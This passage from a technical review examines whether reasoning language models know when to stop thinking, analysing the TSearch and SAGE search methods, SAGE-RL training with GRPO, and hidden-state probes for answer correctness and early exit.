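- In beam search a chain that has stopped thinking goes on competing while it writes its answer, and the search may still drop it in favour of a chain that is thinking. TSearch takes the finished chain out of the competition.

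Huang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 MATH-500 problems, with each method following four chains and returning four. With the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, beam search solved 82% of the problems and averaged 4,472 tokens, while TSearch solved 84% and averaged 2,972. With Qwen3-8B, beam search solved 84% and averaged 4,655 tokens, while TSearch solved 89% and averaged 2,946.

TSearch gets credit for a problem if any of its four responses is right, while greedy decoding and random sampling, which scored 81% or 82%, had one try each. Its three-point lead over random sampling for the smaller model is therefore no evidence that its individual responses are more accurate. Qwen3-8B's 89% is also below the 94.4% it reached with single ordinary responses and the longer limit. Its two scores with single ordinary responses differ by twelve points, which is too much for the choice of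 100 problems to explain and again suggests truncation.

Beam search ranks chains in the same order as TSearch but produced longer responses than random sampling did, so ranking by probability does not by itself favour short chains. TSearch's short responses come from its rule of taking the first available stop.

A likely reason is that rechecking is easy to predict. When a model repeats a sum it has just done, most of the tokens are nearly certain. Suppose the 400-token chain with an average of −0.20 continues with 400 tokens of rechecking that average −0.05. The average for the whole chain improves to −0.125. Measured by Φ, the model is more confident in the chain with the redundant check than in the one that stopped. TSearch never makes this comparison, because it has already accepted the shorter chain. On the project page, Huang and colleagues suggest that models could reason better by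 learning to trust their confident chains, but a model that relied on Φ alone might well keep rechecking.

### Does sampling miss the stop or the chain?

Huang and colleagues also recorded the stop token's rank on the list when it appeared. It consistently ranked first as they widened the Φ search, but in the φ search it ranked lower and fell further as the search widened. They conclude that the model is highly confident about ending a high-confidence chain, but that the stop token "may have a relatively low next-token probability", so greedy and random sampling are likely to overlook many good short chains.

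This wording suggests a single stop token that looks good by Φ and poor by φ. No such token can exist. Take one fixed text of *k* − 1 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to *S*, and compare two possible next tokens, *a* and *b*. Their path confidences are (*S* + φ(*a*))/*k* and (*S* + φ(*b*))/*k*, and the difference between them is

(φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)) / *k*.

The history *S* has dropped out, so φ and Φ rank the next tokens identically. In the invented example, the four continuations of chain A are in the same order in both columns, although averaging narrows the gaps between their scores.

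So when the stop token ranks first by Φ, it is also the most probable next token. This holds even if the ranking covered candidates from all the chains, because a token ranked first overall is also first among the continuations of its own chain. If greedy decoding had reached the same text, it would have stopped there, and random sampling would have chosen the stop token more often than any other token.

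The stop token's rank differs between the two searches because they keep different chains. The φ search tends to end on chains where the stop token ranks in the middle of several candidates, and the Φ search on chains where it ranks first. Ordinary sampling misses the Φ search's chains because it picks a different token earlier, before it reaches the point where they stop. Huang and colleagues are right that sampling misses short, good chains, but the stop token's low rank on other chains doesn't explain why.

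The tolerance results fit this account. For the Φ search, halving TR changed the score by one problem and the length by a few tokens. If the stop token had always ranked first, nothing should have changed, because TSearch is deterministic. Either the stop token ranked lower in a few cases or small hardware rounding differences altered some chains. A run with a TR of 0.125, which at this width accepts only a first-ranked stop, would have been a direct test.

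Random sampling can still miss a stop token that the model ranks first. If the token has a probability of 50%, the sampler picks a different one half the time. If this were the main cause of overthinking, greedy decoding should produce much shorter chains, but in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, the two methods produced chains of nearly equal length. This evidence is suggestive at best, because random sampling also sometimes ends a chain by picking a low-ranked stop token, which greedy decoding never does.

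### Making it easier to stop on an ordinary chain

If sampling mainly hid the point where the model would stop, making the stop token more likely should help, even with no other change to the chain. Liu and Wang had noticed that this token is often among the ten most probable at the end of a sentence, where models tend to prefer words such as "wait" or "but". When they boosted its score in the 7-billion-parameter distillation, responses became 30% shorter, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 65%. Making the model stop more readily on ordinary chains is therefore not enough to explain the 92% from the Φ search.

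A token can rank in the top ten and still have a very low probability. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 492 places where a model wrote "wait", in the 100 responses that used the word most. The model had given "wait" an average probability of 88%, which left 12% for all other tokens. That average is higher than it would be at a typical sentence end, because the model did write "wait" at these places. But at such a place the stop token could rank second with a probability of 3%, and TSearch with a TR of 1 would accept it.

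A more careful rule does better. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, end the thinking only when the stop token is nearly as probable as the best alternative. At the end of each sentence they compute

log (probability of the likeliest other token / probability of the stop token)

and stop if the result is 0.1 or less, which means that the stop token is at least 90% as probable as its closest rival. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, this cut thinking on MATH-500 by 23% and lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.0%. The Φ search cut thinking by 29%. Ordinary sampling therefore does pass by some stops worth taking, and a good part of the saving is available without any search.

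Song and colleagues also forced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer at every sentence end in ordinary chains, then chose the best stopping point in hindsight. On mathematics, stopping there removed 54% of the thinking and brought the error rate down to 6%. Good stopping points are evidently common. But choosing them required an answer key, and with so many forced answers per problem, some will be right by luck. Their practical rule saved much less, which suggests that the stop token's probability marks only some of these points.

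*The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined what makes the stop token the most probable next token in a small Qwen model solving school word problems. Through most of a chain, the stop token was much less likely than other tokens, even after the model could give the right answer if forced to. It became the most probable in a single step, when the model wrote its final-answer sentence. Inserting that sentence earlier, once the model could answer correctly, made the stop token the most probable next token in 94% of chains, compared with only 8% when the sentence contained a different number.

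If the models in Huang and colleagues' study behave the same way, the Φ search may succeed largely by keeping chains that state their answer early. This would explain why the stop token ranks first as soon as it appears on the list. It also fits the idea that sampling misses the chain, because a model stops readily once it has written the answer sentence, but an ordinary chain may take a long time to reach it.

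### Which sense of "know" the search supports

A greedy chain can finish only when the stop token ranks first, so even a chain that has rechecked its answer ten times ends with a first-ranked stop. The Decoder reports the first-ranked stop as a sign that "the model knows it's done", but it shows only that stopping is the model's most likely next step at that moment. It doesn't show whether the model could have stopped much earlier.

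In the search sense of "know", the model does know when to stop. On their conference poster, Huang and colleagues describe TSearch as "revealing the existence of concise yet effective reasoning paths within the model". Their experiments support this description, although the gain in accuracy is less certain than the main test suggests. The model's probabilities are good enough for the search to keep sensible chains, some of which are short and correct. The rest comes from the search itself, which follows several chains and ends when one of them stops.

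The signal sense requires the stop token to behave differently on right and wrong answers. The best Φ search returned eight wrong answers out of 100. If the stop token consistently ranked first, it presumably did so on most of those too, and so showed only that the model had settled on an answer. Huang and colleagues do not report the token's rank or probability separately for correct and incorrect chains, although their search must have computed both.

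## SAGE and SAGE-RL: sampling whole steps, then training on the results

TSearch re-ranks its candidate chains after every token, which is cumbersome and far from how people normally run a language model. Huang and colleagues therefore built SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), a search that advances by whole reasoning steps and generates each one by random sampling. In SAGE-RL, they used SAGE to generate some of the practice responses for reinforcement learning. After this training, the model writes a single, shorter response in the usual way, without any search.

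### From tokens to steps

The stop token comes only at the end of a step, so branching in the middle of a step can't find an earlier stop. It also produces little variety. For example, branches that start after "200 + 600 =" have little room to differ. Huang and colleagues ran TSearch from chains cut off after a complete step and from chains cut off at a random position, then used a small text-comparison model to score how similar the resulting branches were. The similarity was 0.69 for branches from complete steps and 0.89 for branches from random positions.

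Like TSearch, SAGE has an exploration width, *m*. In each round:

1. The model writes 2*m* alternative next steps for each of the *m* unfinished chains. A step ends with a blank line or with the stop token.
2. SAGE sets aside, as finished, every chain whose new step ends with the stop token.
3. It ranks the other chains by path confidence (Φ) and keeps the best *m*.

The search ends when it has the requested number of finished chains, *r*. The model then writes an answer after each chain by greedy decoding. SAGE(2,1) means a search with a width of 2 that returns one chain. If more chains finish in the last round than the search needs, Huang and colleagues' example code keeps those with the highest Φ.

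SAGE has no tolerance setting for the stop token's rank. Huang and colleagues dropped it because the stop token had consistently ranked first when it appeared in the Φ search. TSearch under its loosest rule accepts any stop token on its list, even one with a probability of 3%, whereas SAGE can accept a stop only if the model draws it. At a width of 2, SAGE makes eight draws per round. If both chains have reached a point where the stop token has a 3% chance, the probability that at least one draw is a stop is 1 − 0.97⁸, or 22%. If the stop token has a 10% chance, as in the invented example of the ties, that probability is 57%.

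On the 100 MATH-500 problems of the main TSearch experiment, SAGE with a width of 4 solved 92% and averaged 2,655 tokens. TSearch also solved 92%, averaging 2,609 tokens. The two searches clearly behave similarly, though 100 problems are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

### What the search gains and what it costs

Huang and colleagues also compared SAGE(2,1) with a simpler version that follows a single chain and draws one step at a time, which is equivalent to random sampling with a limit on the number of steps. They tested both on MATH-500 and AMC23 with the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, gradually raising the step limit. Under tight limits, SAGE solved more problems at a similar length because more of its chains finished before the limit. Under generous limits, its chains were shorter and it was still more accurate. Accuracy improved more for DeepScaleR and on the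 harder AMC23, while length fell more for the weaker model and on MATH-500.

This is better evidence than the main TSearch experiment, since truncation can't explain a gap that persists under generous limits, and Huang and colleagues averaged over 4 runs on one test and 16 on the other. But it doesn't show how much Φ contributes. SAGE draws eight steps for every one the single chain draws, and it would produce shorter responses even if it kept unfinished chains at random. The example code includes a switch that turns off the ranking by Φ, but Huang and colleagues report no run with the ranking off.

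The search takes a lot of memory and computation. Huang and colleagues estimate that SAGE needs about 2*m* times the memory of a single chain. In theory it takes no more time, because the extra steps can run in parallel. But each of the *m* chains gets 2*m* continuations, so the model writes 2*m*² steps per round, which is 8 at a width of 2 and 32 at a width of 4. At the wider setting, producing a finished chain of 2,234 thinking tokens would take roughly 70,000 tokens of generated thinking, if the discarded steps are about as long as the ones kept.

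That is about eight times what TSearch generates at the same width. TSearch gets the probabilities of all possible next tokens from a single pass through the model, whereas SAGE has to write every candidate step in full. But SAGE needs less bookkeeping, since standard software can write a whole step before anything needs ranking. On Huang and colleagues' eight graphics processors, the time per response rose with the width, and rose faster beyond 2, so they chose a width of 2.

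In a Hugging Face reply about how much computation the search takes, Huang and colleagues said the efficiency gains were mainly in the models trained with SAGE-RL, so the practical case for the method depends on that training.

### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each response with the right answer and 0 to the rest. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of correct responses more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely.

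GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, judges each response against the others in its group. If response *i* has the reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

SAGE-RL keeps this formula and changes only where the responses come from. In each group of eight, SAGE(2,2) supplies two and random sampling supplies six. Huang and colleagues decided against training the model to copy SAGE's chains because they worried this would limit how well it could reason.

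Suppose five of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each incorrect response has an advantage of −0.625/0.484 = −1.29. The lengths in the table below are invented.

| Source | Tokens | Answer | Advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
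| SAGE | 2,000 | right | +0.77 | +0.39 |
| SAGE | 2,500 | right | +0.77 | +0.31 |
| Random sampling | 3,000 | right | +0.77 | +0.26 |
| Random sampling | 4,000 | right | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| Random sampling | 6,000 | right | +0.77 | +0.13 |
| Random sampling | 4,000 | wrong | −1.29 | −0.32 |
| Random sampling | 7,000 | wrong | −1.29 | −0.18 |
| Random sampling | 8,000 | wrong | −1.29 | −0.16 |

A right answer in 2,000 tokens has the same advantage as a right answer in 6,000, so the reward doesn't favour brevity. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The problems a model always solves, where rechecking looks most wasteful, therefore contribute nothing to the shortening. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different method, also called SAGE, that handles groups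 with no right answers by having the model write itself a hint.

### Why the responses get shorter

Huang and colleagues attribute the shortening to SAGE's higher success rate. In the table, both SAGE responses are correct and have an average advantage of +0.77, while the other six average −0.26. Training on this group makes responses like SAGE's more likely relative to the rest. If SAGE's responses are usually shorter and more often correct, the model learns to write shorter responses even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

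The way GRPO spreads the advantage over a response also matters. The training maximizes

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*yᵢ*|) Σₜ min(*wᵢₜAᵢ*, clip(*wᵢₜ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Aᵢ*),

where *G* is the number of responses in the group and |*yᵢ*| is the length of response *i* in tokens. The ratio *wᵢₜ* compares a token's probability in the updated model with its probability in the model that wrote the response. The clipping removes any benefit from moving that probability very far in one round. At the start of an update all the ratios are 1, so each token in a response receives an equal share of its advantage, *Aᵢ*/|*yᵢ*|.

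Two correct responses might be identical up to the first "$800", where one stops after 500 tokens and the other writes "Wait" and continues to 950. The stop token receives a weight of 0.77/500, or 0.0015, and "Wait" receives 0.77/950, or 0.0008. Although both responses are correct, training reinforces stopping nearly twice as strongly as continuing. Among wrong responses, the division favors longer ones, because they receive a smaller penalty per token.

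Plain GRPO has this built-in preference too, but SAGE-RL puts more early stops in the group than ordinary sampling would. In the invented example, the model stops after "$800" 10% of the time, but the search finds a stop there 57% of the time. The ratio *w* doesn't correct for this, because it compares the updated model with its earlier version, not with SAGE. Early stops that follow a right answer have a positive advantage, so to some extent the model is learning to imitate the search.

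Huang and colleagues repeated the training for two of their models with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which calculates one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. They expected GSPO to suit SAGE better because a chain chosen for its overall confidence may contain individually unlikely tokens that GRPO would clip. GSPO's ratio also involves an average over the response's tokens, so training still favors short right answers. The results were similar and slightly better overall.

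### Results against plain GRPO

Huang and colleagues trained all four models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, for 600 rounds with a batch size of 32. Each model's plain GRPO run used the same problems and settings, and differed only in the source of two of every eight responses. The most striking result came from the 7-billion-parameter distillation on MATH-500. SAGE-GRPO raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% and shortened its responses from 3,871 tokens to 2,141, while plain GRPO reached 92.0% with 3,219 tokens.

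The next table averages the changes from the original model over all six tests.

| Model | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: tokens | SAGE-GRPO: accuracy | SAGE-GRPO: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | +2.5 points | −27% | +4.1 points | −40% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +2.5 points | −11% | +3.2 points | −19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | +1.3 points | −27% | +2.2 points | −46% |
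| Qwen3-8B | −0.8 points | −30% | +0.2 points | −48% |
| All four | +1.4 points | −24% | +2.4 points | −38% |

On the project page, Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.1% and a 44.1% reduction in tokens. They don't specify which models or versions this average covers, and it doesn't match the four-model average here. By either average, ordinary training accounts for more than half of both gains. SAGE adds about one percentage point of accuracy and increases the reduction in length from roughly a quarter to well over a third.

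The extra cut in length is beyond reasonable doubt, since it appears for every model on every test. The extra accuracy is less certain. On AIME 2025, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than SAGE-GRPO for two of the four models and the same for Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues repeated the training for the smallest model with four other combinations of settings. SAGE-GRPO beat plain GRPO on AIME 2025 by 2.4 or 2.5 points every time, which is oddly consistent for separate training runs and a test of 30 problems.

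They also varied the search used in training, again with the smallest model.

| Training | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: tokens | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | OlympiadBench: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 83.6% | 3,907 | 34.2% | 6,323 |
| With SAGE(1,1) | 84.0% | 3,416 | 34.5% | 5,857 |
| With SAGE(2,1) | 84.2% | 2,952 | 35.2% | 5,267 |
| With SAGE(2,2) | 84.8% | 2,915 | 36.9% | 5,050 |

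Widening the search from 1 to 2 shortened the responses far more than adding a second SAGE response to the group did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the width matters a great deal and that the number of SAGE responses matters relatively little. But the second SAGE response improved accuracy more, adding 0.6 and 1.7 points on these two tests, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 for the extra width. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

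A wider search both finds more stops and compares more chains, so this experiment can't show which of the two the model learns from. Filling the two places in the group with the shortest of several random responses would help separate them. Shrivastava and colleagues have a similar training method, which draws extra responses and keeps the ones that suit the training goal. Huang and colleagues discuss that method but leave it out of their tables.

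### Results against rival methods

Most of the rival methods in the tables reward or enforce brevity directly. According to Huang and colleagues, LC-R1 and Efficient Reasoning penalize length in the reward, ThinkPrune trains the model under a fixed token budget, and AdaptThink chooses a thinking pattern based on the problem's difficulty. GRPO-LEAD is a version of GRPO that accounts for difficulty and aims for concise answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, on which Huang and colleagues did not test ThinkPrune.

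| Method | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: tokens | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| LC-R1 | 87.3% | 2,076 | 35.7% | 7,458 |
| AdaptThink | 88.9% | 2,199 | 35.0% | 7,807 |
| Efficient Reasoning | 89.8% | 2,408 | 36.2% | 7,501 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 89.5% | 2,752 | 36.1% | 7,842 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |

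On MATH-500, SAGE-GRPO's responses are about as short as those of the most concise rival, but it avoids that rival's two-to-four-point loss in accuracy. ThinkPrune loses accuracy on the smaller models, as the other rivals do. It cut DeepScaleR's MATH-500 responses to 2,946 tokens, slightly fewer than SAGE-GRPO's 3,117, but scored 82.5% against SAGE-GRPO's 88.8%.

SAGE-GRPO's advantage doesn't hold on every test. On Minerva, the test of university-level problems, all four rival methods improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with GRPO-LEAD raising it by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 for SAGE-GRPO. The Decoder therefore overgeneralizes when it reports that methods like LC-R1, ThinkPrune and AdaptThink save tokens at the expense of accuracy.

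Huang and colleagues argue that building brevity into the training objective can impair reasoning. This fits most of the table but isn't a general rule. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the reward and reported 30% shorter answers with 4% higher accuracy across four models and seven tests. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* describes another approach, Just-Enough Thinking, which cuts practice responses short during training.

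### Where the saved tokens come from

Huang and colleagues measured RFCS again after SAGE-GRPO training. A much smaller share of correct responses continued past the first correct answer, and the average RFCS rose markedly, though they show the values only in a chart. In one printed example, the smallest model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Before training, it finds the answer, double-checks it and restates it, using 1,381 tokens. After training, it confirms the angle once and states the result, using 712 tokens.

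So the trained models do stop sooner after a right answer, but this can't account for all of the saving. Kang and colleagues found that on AIME 2025 the original 7-billion-parameter model wrote only about 10% of its thinking after its first candidate answer, and Qwen3-8B about 23%. Stopping at the first answer would therefore have saved much less than SAGE-GRPO did, which shortened the two models' responses on that test by 47% and 45%.

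The two studies sampled under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A large part of the saving must come from shortening the reasoning before the first answer, or from shortening failed attempts that used to run for thousands of tokens. Both are useful, but neither requires the model to recognize that it has finished.

The length limit in training probably explains some of this. Huang and colleagues allowed 9,216 tokens per practice example, 1,024 for the question and 8,192 for the response. A response that reaches the limit without an answer gets a reward of 0. Qwen3-8B originally averaged 18,342 tokens on AIME 2025, more than twice the limit, so on problems of that difficulty the training mostly rewards the model for finishing in time. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation for plain GRPO, which shortened Qwen3-8B's responses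 by 30% without SAGE.

The 8,192-token limit also affects some of the evidence for faster learning. Huang and colleagues tracked accuracy on MATH-500 during training, and SAGE-GRPO improved faster than plain GRPO. But they ran these tests with the same limit, so a model that writes less will score better simply because fewer of its responses are cut off. The final results, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, are the fairer measure.

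### Accuracy losses and running costs

On AIME 2025, SAGE-GSPO halved the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses, from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens, while accuracy fell 1.3 points, from 67.3% to 66.0%. SAGE-GRPO averaged 10,052 tokens and lost 0.7 points. The Decoder mistakenly attributes the 9,183-token result to SAGE-GRPO and describes it as achieved "without losing accuracy", though both methods lost some.

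Losses of this size could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is around two points if we treat the responses as independent. Plain GRPO also lost 0.7 points and plain GSPO lost 1.1, so the search is probably not the cause. A more likely cause is that the length limit in training was far below the model's usual response length. SAGE-GRPO also lost 1.2 points on OlympiadBench, although SAGE-GSPO did not.

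Huang and colleagues estimate that running time fell by more than 40% for most models and tests. They multiplied the average response length by a constant instead of timing the trained models, so the figure only restates the reduction in tokens. This approximation is sensible for short questions, because each further token takes about the same time to generate, but the reduction may be different on a busy service that handles many requests at once.

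Huang and colleagues mention code generation alongside mathematics as a task that calls for step-by-step answers. They report no results for code generation or general reasoning, so they offer no evidence that the habit of shorter reasoning carries over to either.

### Knowledge revealed or a habit instilled

Huang and colleagues write of unleashing an ability the model already has, but on their conference poster they describe SAGE-RL as "enabling the model to internalize efficient reasoning patterns", which sounds more like the model acquiring a new one.

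The model certainly had part of this ability before training, because it wrote every practice response itself, including SAGE's, and so could already produce short correct chains. Research on this kind of training is consistent with this. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), whose paper *SAGE* describes an unrelated method of the same name, note that training with verifiable rewards reliably improves pass@1 but often brings no comparable gain in pass@k. This raises the question of whether such training teaches new abilities or only makes a model better at producing what it could already produce. Huang and colleagues don't report pass@k for their trained models, though those results would have helped settle the question here.

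But training a model on its own outputs can also teach it a habit. If it sometimes writes at length and sometimes briefly, training can make it write briefly more often, whether or not its current answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that SAGE-RL moved the model's probabilities further from the original than plain GRPO did, and they explain that the efficient patterns "differ markedly from the original ones". This counts slightly against the claim that the model already knew when to stop. It doesn't refute the claim, because raising the stop token's probability from 10% to 90% after a finished answer would be a large change at one point in the chain and would leave the rest alone. Breaking the shift down by position could show whether training mainly changed where the model stops or changed its whole style of writing. The large savings on AIME 2025 suggest that it changed more than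 the stops.

The accuracy figures rule out the possibility that the model merely learned to stop at its first answer. By Kang and colleagues' count, the 7-billion-parameter model's thinking after its first answer added more than five points on MATH-500, so stopping there should have lowered accuracy by about that much. With SAGE-GRPO, accuracy rose by 1.4 points instead. Either the first answers improved or the model kept checking where checking helped, but the published results don't show which.

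The reward does encourage the model to tell these cases apart. In the group of eight, an early stop on a right answer would have an advantage of +0.77, and an early stop on a wrong one −1.29. If the model's internal activity already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, training could connect that distinction to the stop token, and "unleashing" would be a fair description. But the distinction would have to be present in the model before this training, when it first writes "$800". We could test whether the trained model makes the distinction by comparing how soon it stops after right and wrong first answers. We can't use RFCS for this because it excludes every response with a wrong final answer.

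## Readings of a model's internal state while it thinks

Huang and colleagues worked only with the probabilities a model gives to its next token. For each token, the model passes a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, through dozens of layers that revise it, and computes the probabilities from the final version. A hidden state could indicate that the current answer is right even if this barely affects whether the model picks "Wait" or the stop token. The model would then know when to stop in the signal sense, but path confidence, the average TSearch uses to rank chains, might not reveal it.

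### How to build a probe

Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from hidden states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built theirs in four steps:

1. They cut chains of thought into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged chunks until each contained an intermediate answer.
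2. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each intermediate answer with the answer key and labelled it right or wrong.
3. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk.
4. They trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state, then tested it on new problems.

In its simplest form, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. This form was enough for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and test. That matters because a powerful classifier might work out for itself whether an answer is right, whereas a weighted sum can only pick up information that is already there in a simple form.

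The six models were QwQ-32B and five distillations of DeepSeek-R1, including the two in Huang and colleagues' study. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, AIME and a set of logic questions called KnowLogic. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. For an 8-billion-parameter distillation based on Meta's Llama, the probe reached 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic.

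Accuracy alone can overstate how well a probe works. The probe for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model correctly classified 87% of the intermediate answers on MATH as right or wrong, but about 80% of that model's answers in the training data were right, so labeling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate.

### Calibration and early exit

A probe is calibrated if its scores match the actual chances of being right. Suppose it scores 100 answers at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.6. If it were perfectly calibrated, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would be right. If 84 and 62 are right, the gaps are 6 and 2 points, which average to a calibration error of 0.04. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.03 on MATH for both the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distillations, and 0.10 or less for 21 of the 24 combinations. A calibrated score estimates *q*, the chance that the current answer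 is right. A model needs *q* to decide whether another check is worthwhile.

They then used the probe for early exit, which means ending a model's thinking from outside when a signal suggests it has done enough. For the Llama distillation on MATH, stopping at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. A simpler rule, which stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers, was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

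Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't make full use of this information when they think. That would be knowledge in the stricter version of the signal sense, but not in the action sense. This result is closer to Huang and colleagues' claim than anything in their own search experiments, but only if the probe really detects whether the answer is correct.

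### Is the answer right, or is the problem easy?

A probe can score well just by recognizing easy problems, even if it can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same problem. In the earlier example, a model solves an easy problem nine times out of ten and a hard one three times out of ten. Suppose a probe gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.3. Ten attempts at each problem produce 12 right and 8 wrong attempts, which form 96 pairs. The probe ranks 63 of them correctly, ties on 30 and gets 3 wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is (63 + 15)/96, or 0.81. It is also perfectly calibrated.

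Such a probe would even work well for early exit. With a threshold of 0.85, it would accept the first answer to the easy problem and let the model finish the hard one. This would save tokens with little loss of accuracy and could well work better than stopping after a fixed number of answers, so the savings that Zhang and colleagues found don't establish what their probe measures.

A probe that predicts success may be detecting only how hard the problem is, as Bulut (2026) shows in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a response, using 128 MATH problems with 256 responses each from the 7-billion-parameter distillation. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. When Bulut compared only responses to the same problem, the AUROC fell to 0.496, and it stayed near chance at every point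 tested up to 512 tokens. Difficulty is evidently easy to read from hidden states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a model's chance of success can be predicted from its hidden states before it writes anything, and that the difficulty encoded there is specific to the model and differs from human judgements.

Bulut predicts that the same control would substantially shrink Zhang and colleagues' results. It might not, because their probe reads the hidden state just after an intermediate answer, when the model has an answer to judge, while Bulut's covers only the opening of the chain. But part of their evidence does seem to reflect difficulty. They report that the probe was already about 65% accurate a tenth of the way into a chunk, long before the chunk's answer, compared with a peak of 79%.

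Evidence from right and wrong attempts at the same problem is mixed:

- Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that wrong attempts got higher error scores on average in four ordinary language models, though the difference was small in one of them. In the 7-billion-parameter distillation, the only reasoning model they tested this way, they found no such effect. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, so the test was weak.
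- Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any stated answer, scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. On grade-school mathematics the test was inconclusive.

Researchers have also tested whether the hidden states reveal anything that the text doesn't. In Kirin's experiments, a language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two models on hard mathematics: Qwen3-8B, which Huang and colleagues also used, and a 4-billion-parameter version. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such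 as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 and 0.78.

Their probe also did poorly where it would matter most for stopping. They sampled many continuations from points along each wrong chain to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. Some chains were recoverable from every point tested, so more thinking had a real chance of fixing them. For Qwen3-8B, the probe rated 47% of these chains as more likely right than wrong, along with 81% of the chains that had become unrecoverable partway through. An early exit at that threshold would have accepted every wrong answer the probe rated this way.

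### Is the answer right, or has the model settled on it?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked when a model's eventual answer, right or wrong, can be read from its internal state. They studied the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, both much larger than the models Huang and colleagues studied. The easier of their two tests, MMLU-Redux, has four-option questions from 57 subjects, and many of the questions mainly require recall. The harder test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions.

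They compared three ways of predicting the final letter from an unfinished chain. The first was a probe that combines hidden states from all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily. The second was to cut the chain off and make the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the unfinished chain and identified which answer, if any, the text pointed to.

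On MMLU-Redux, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well from the start of its thinking, while the monitor could only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative, meaning that the text still reads like deliberation after the model has internally become confident. They measure it by the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy change along the chain. A difference near zero means the written steps and the internal answer develop together.

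| Measure | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: probe accuracy, averaged over the chain | 88% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1: gap between probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS: gap between probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-R1: tokens saved by early exit, keeping 97% of its accuracy | 68% | 50% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The savings in the table are less certain than they appear, because the paper's abstract gives them as up to 80% and 30%. The early exits used the probe's prediction as the answer, which works for questions with four options, but a probe of this kind can't answer an open mathematics problem.

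The final answer was harder to read in smaller models. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 64% for the 7-billion-parameter distillation and 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, whose final answer was close to unreadable at the start. Boppana and colleagues suggest that smaller models know less and so have to work out more in the chain. If so, the models that Huang and colleagues studied may need to reason through many of the easy questions for which DeepSeek-R1 already has an answer.

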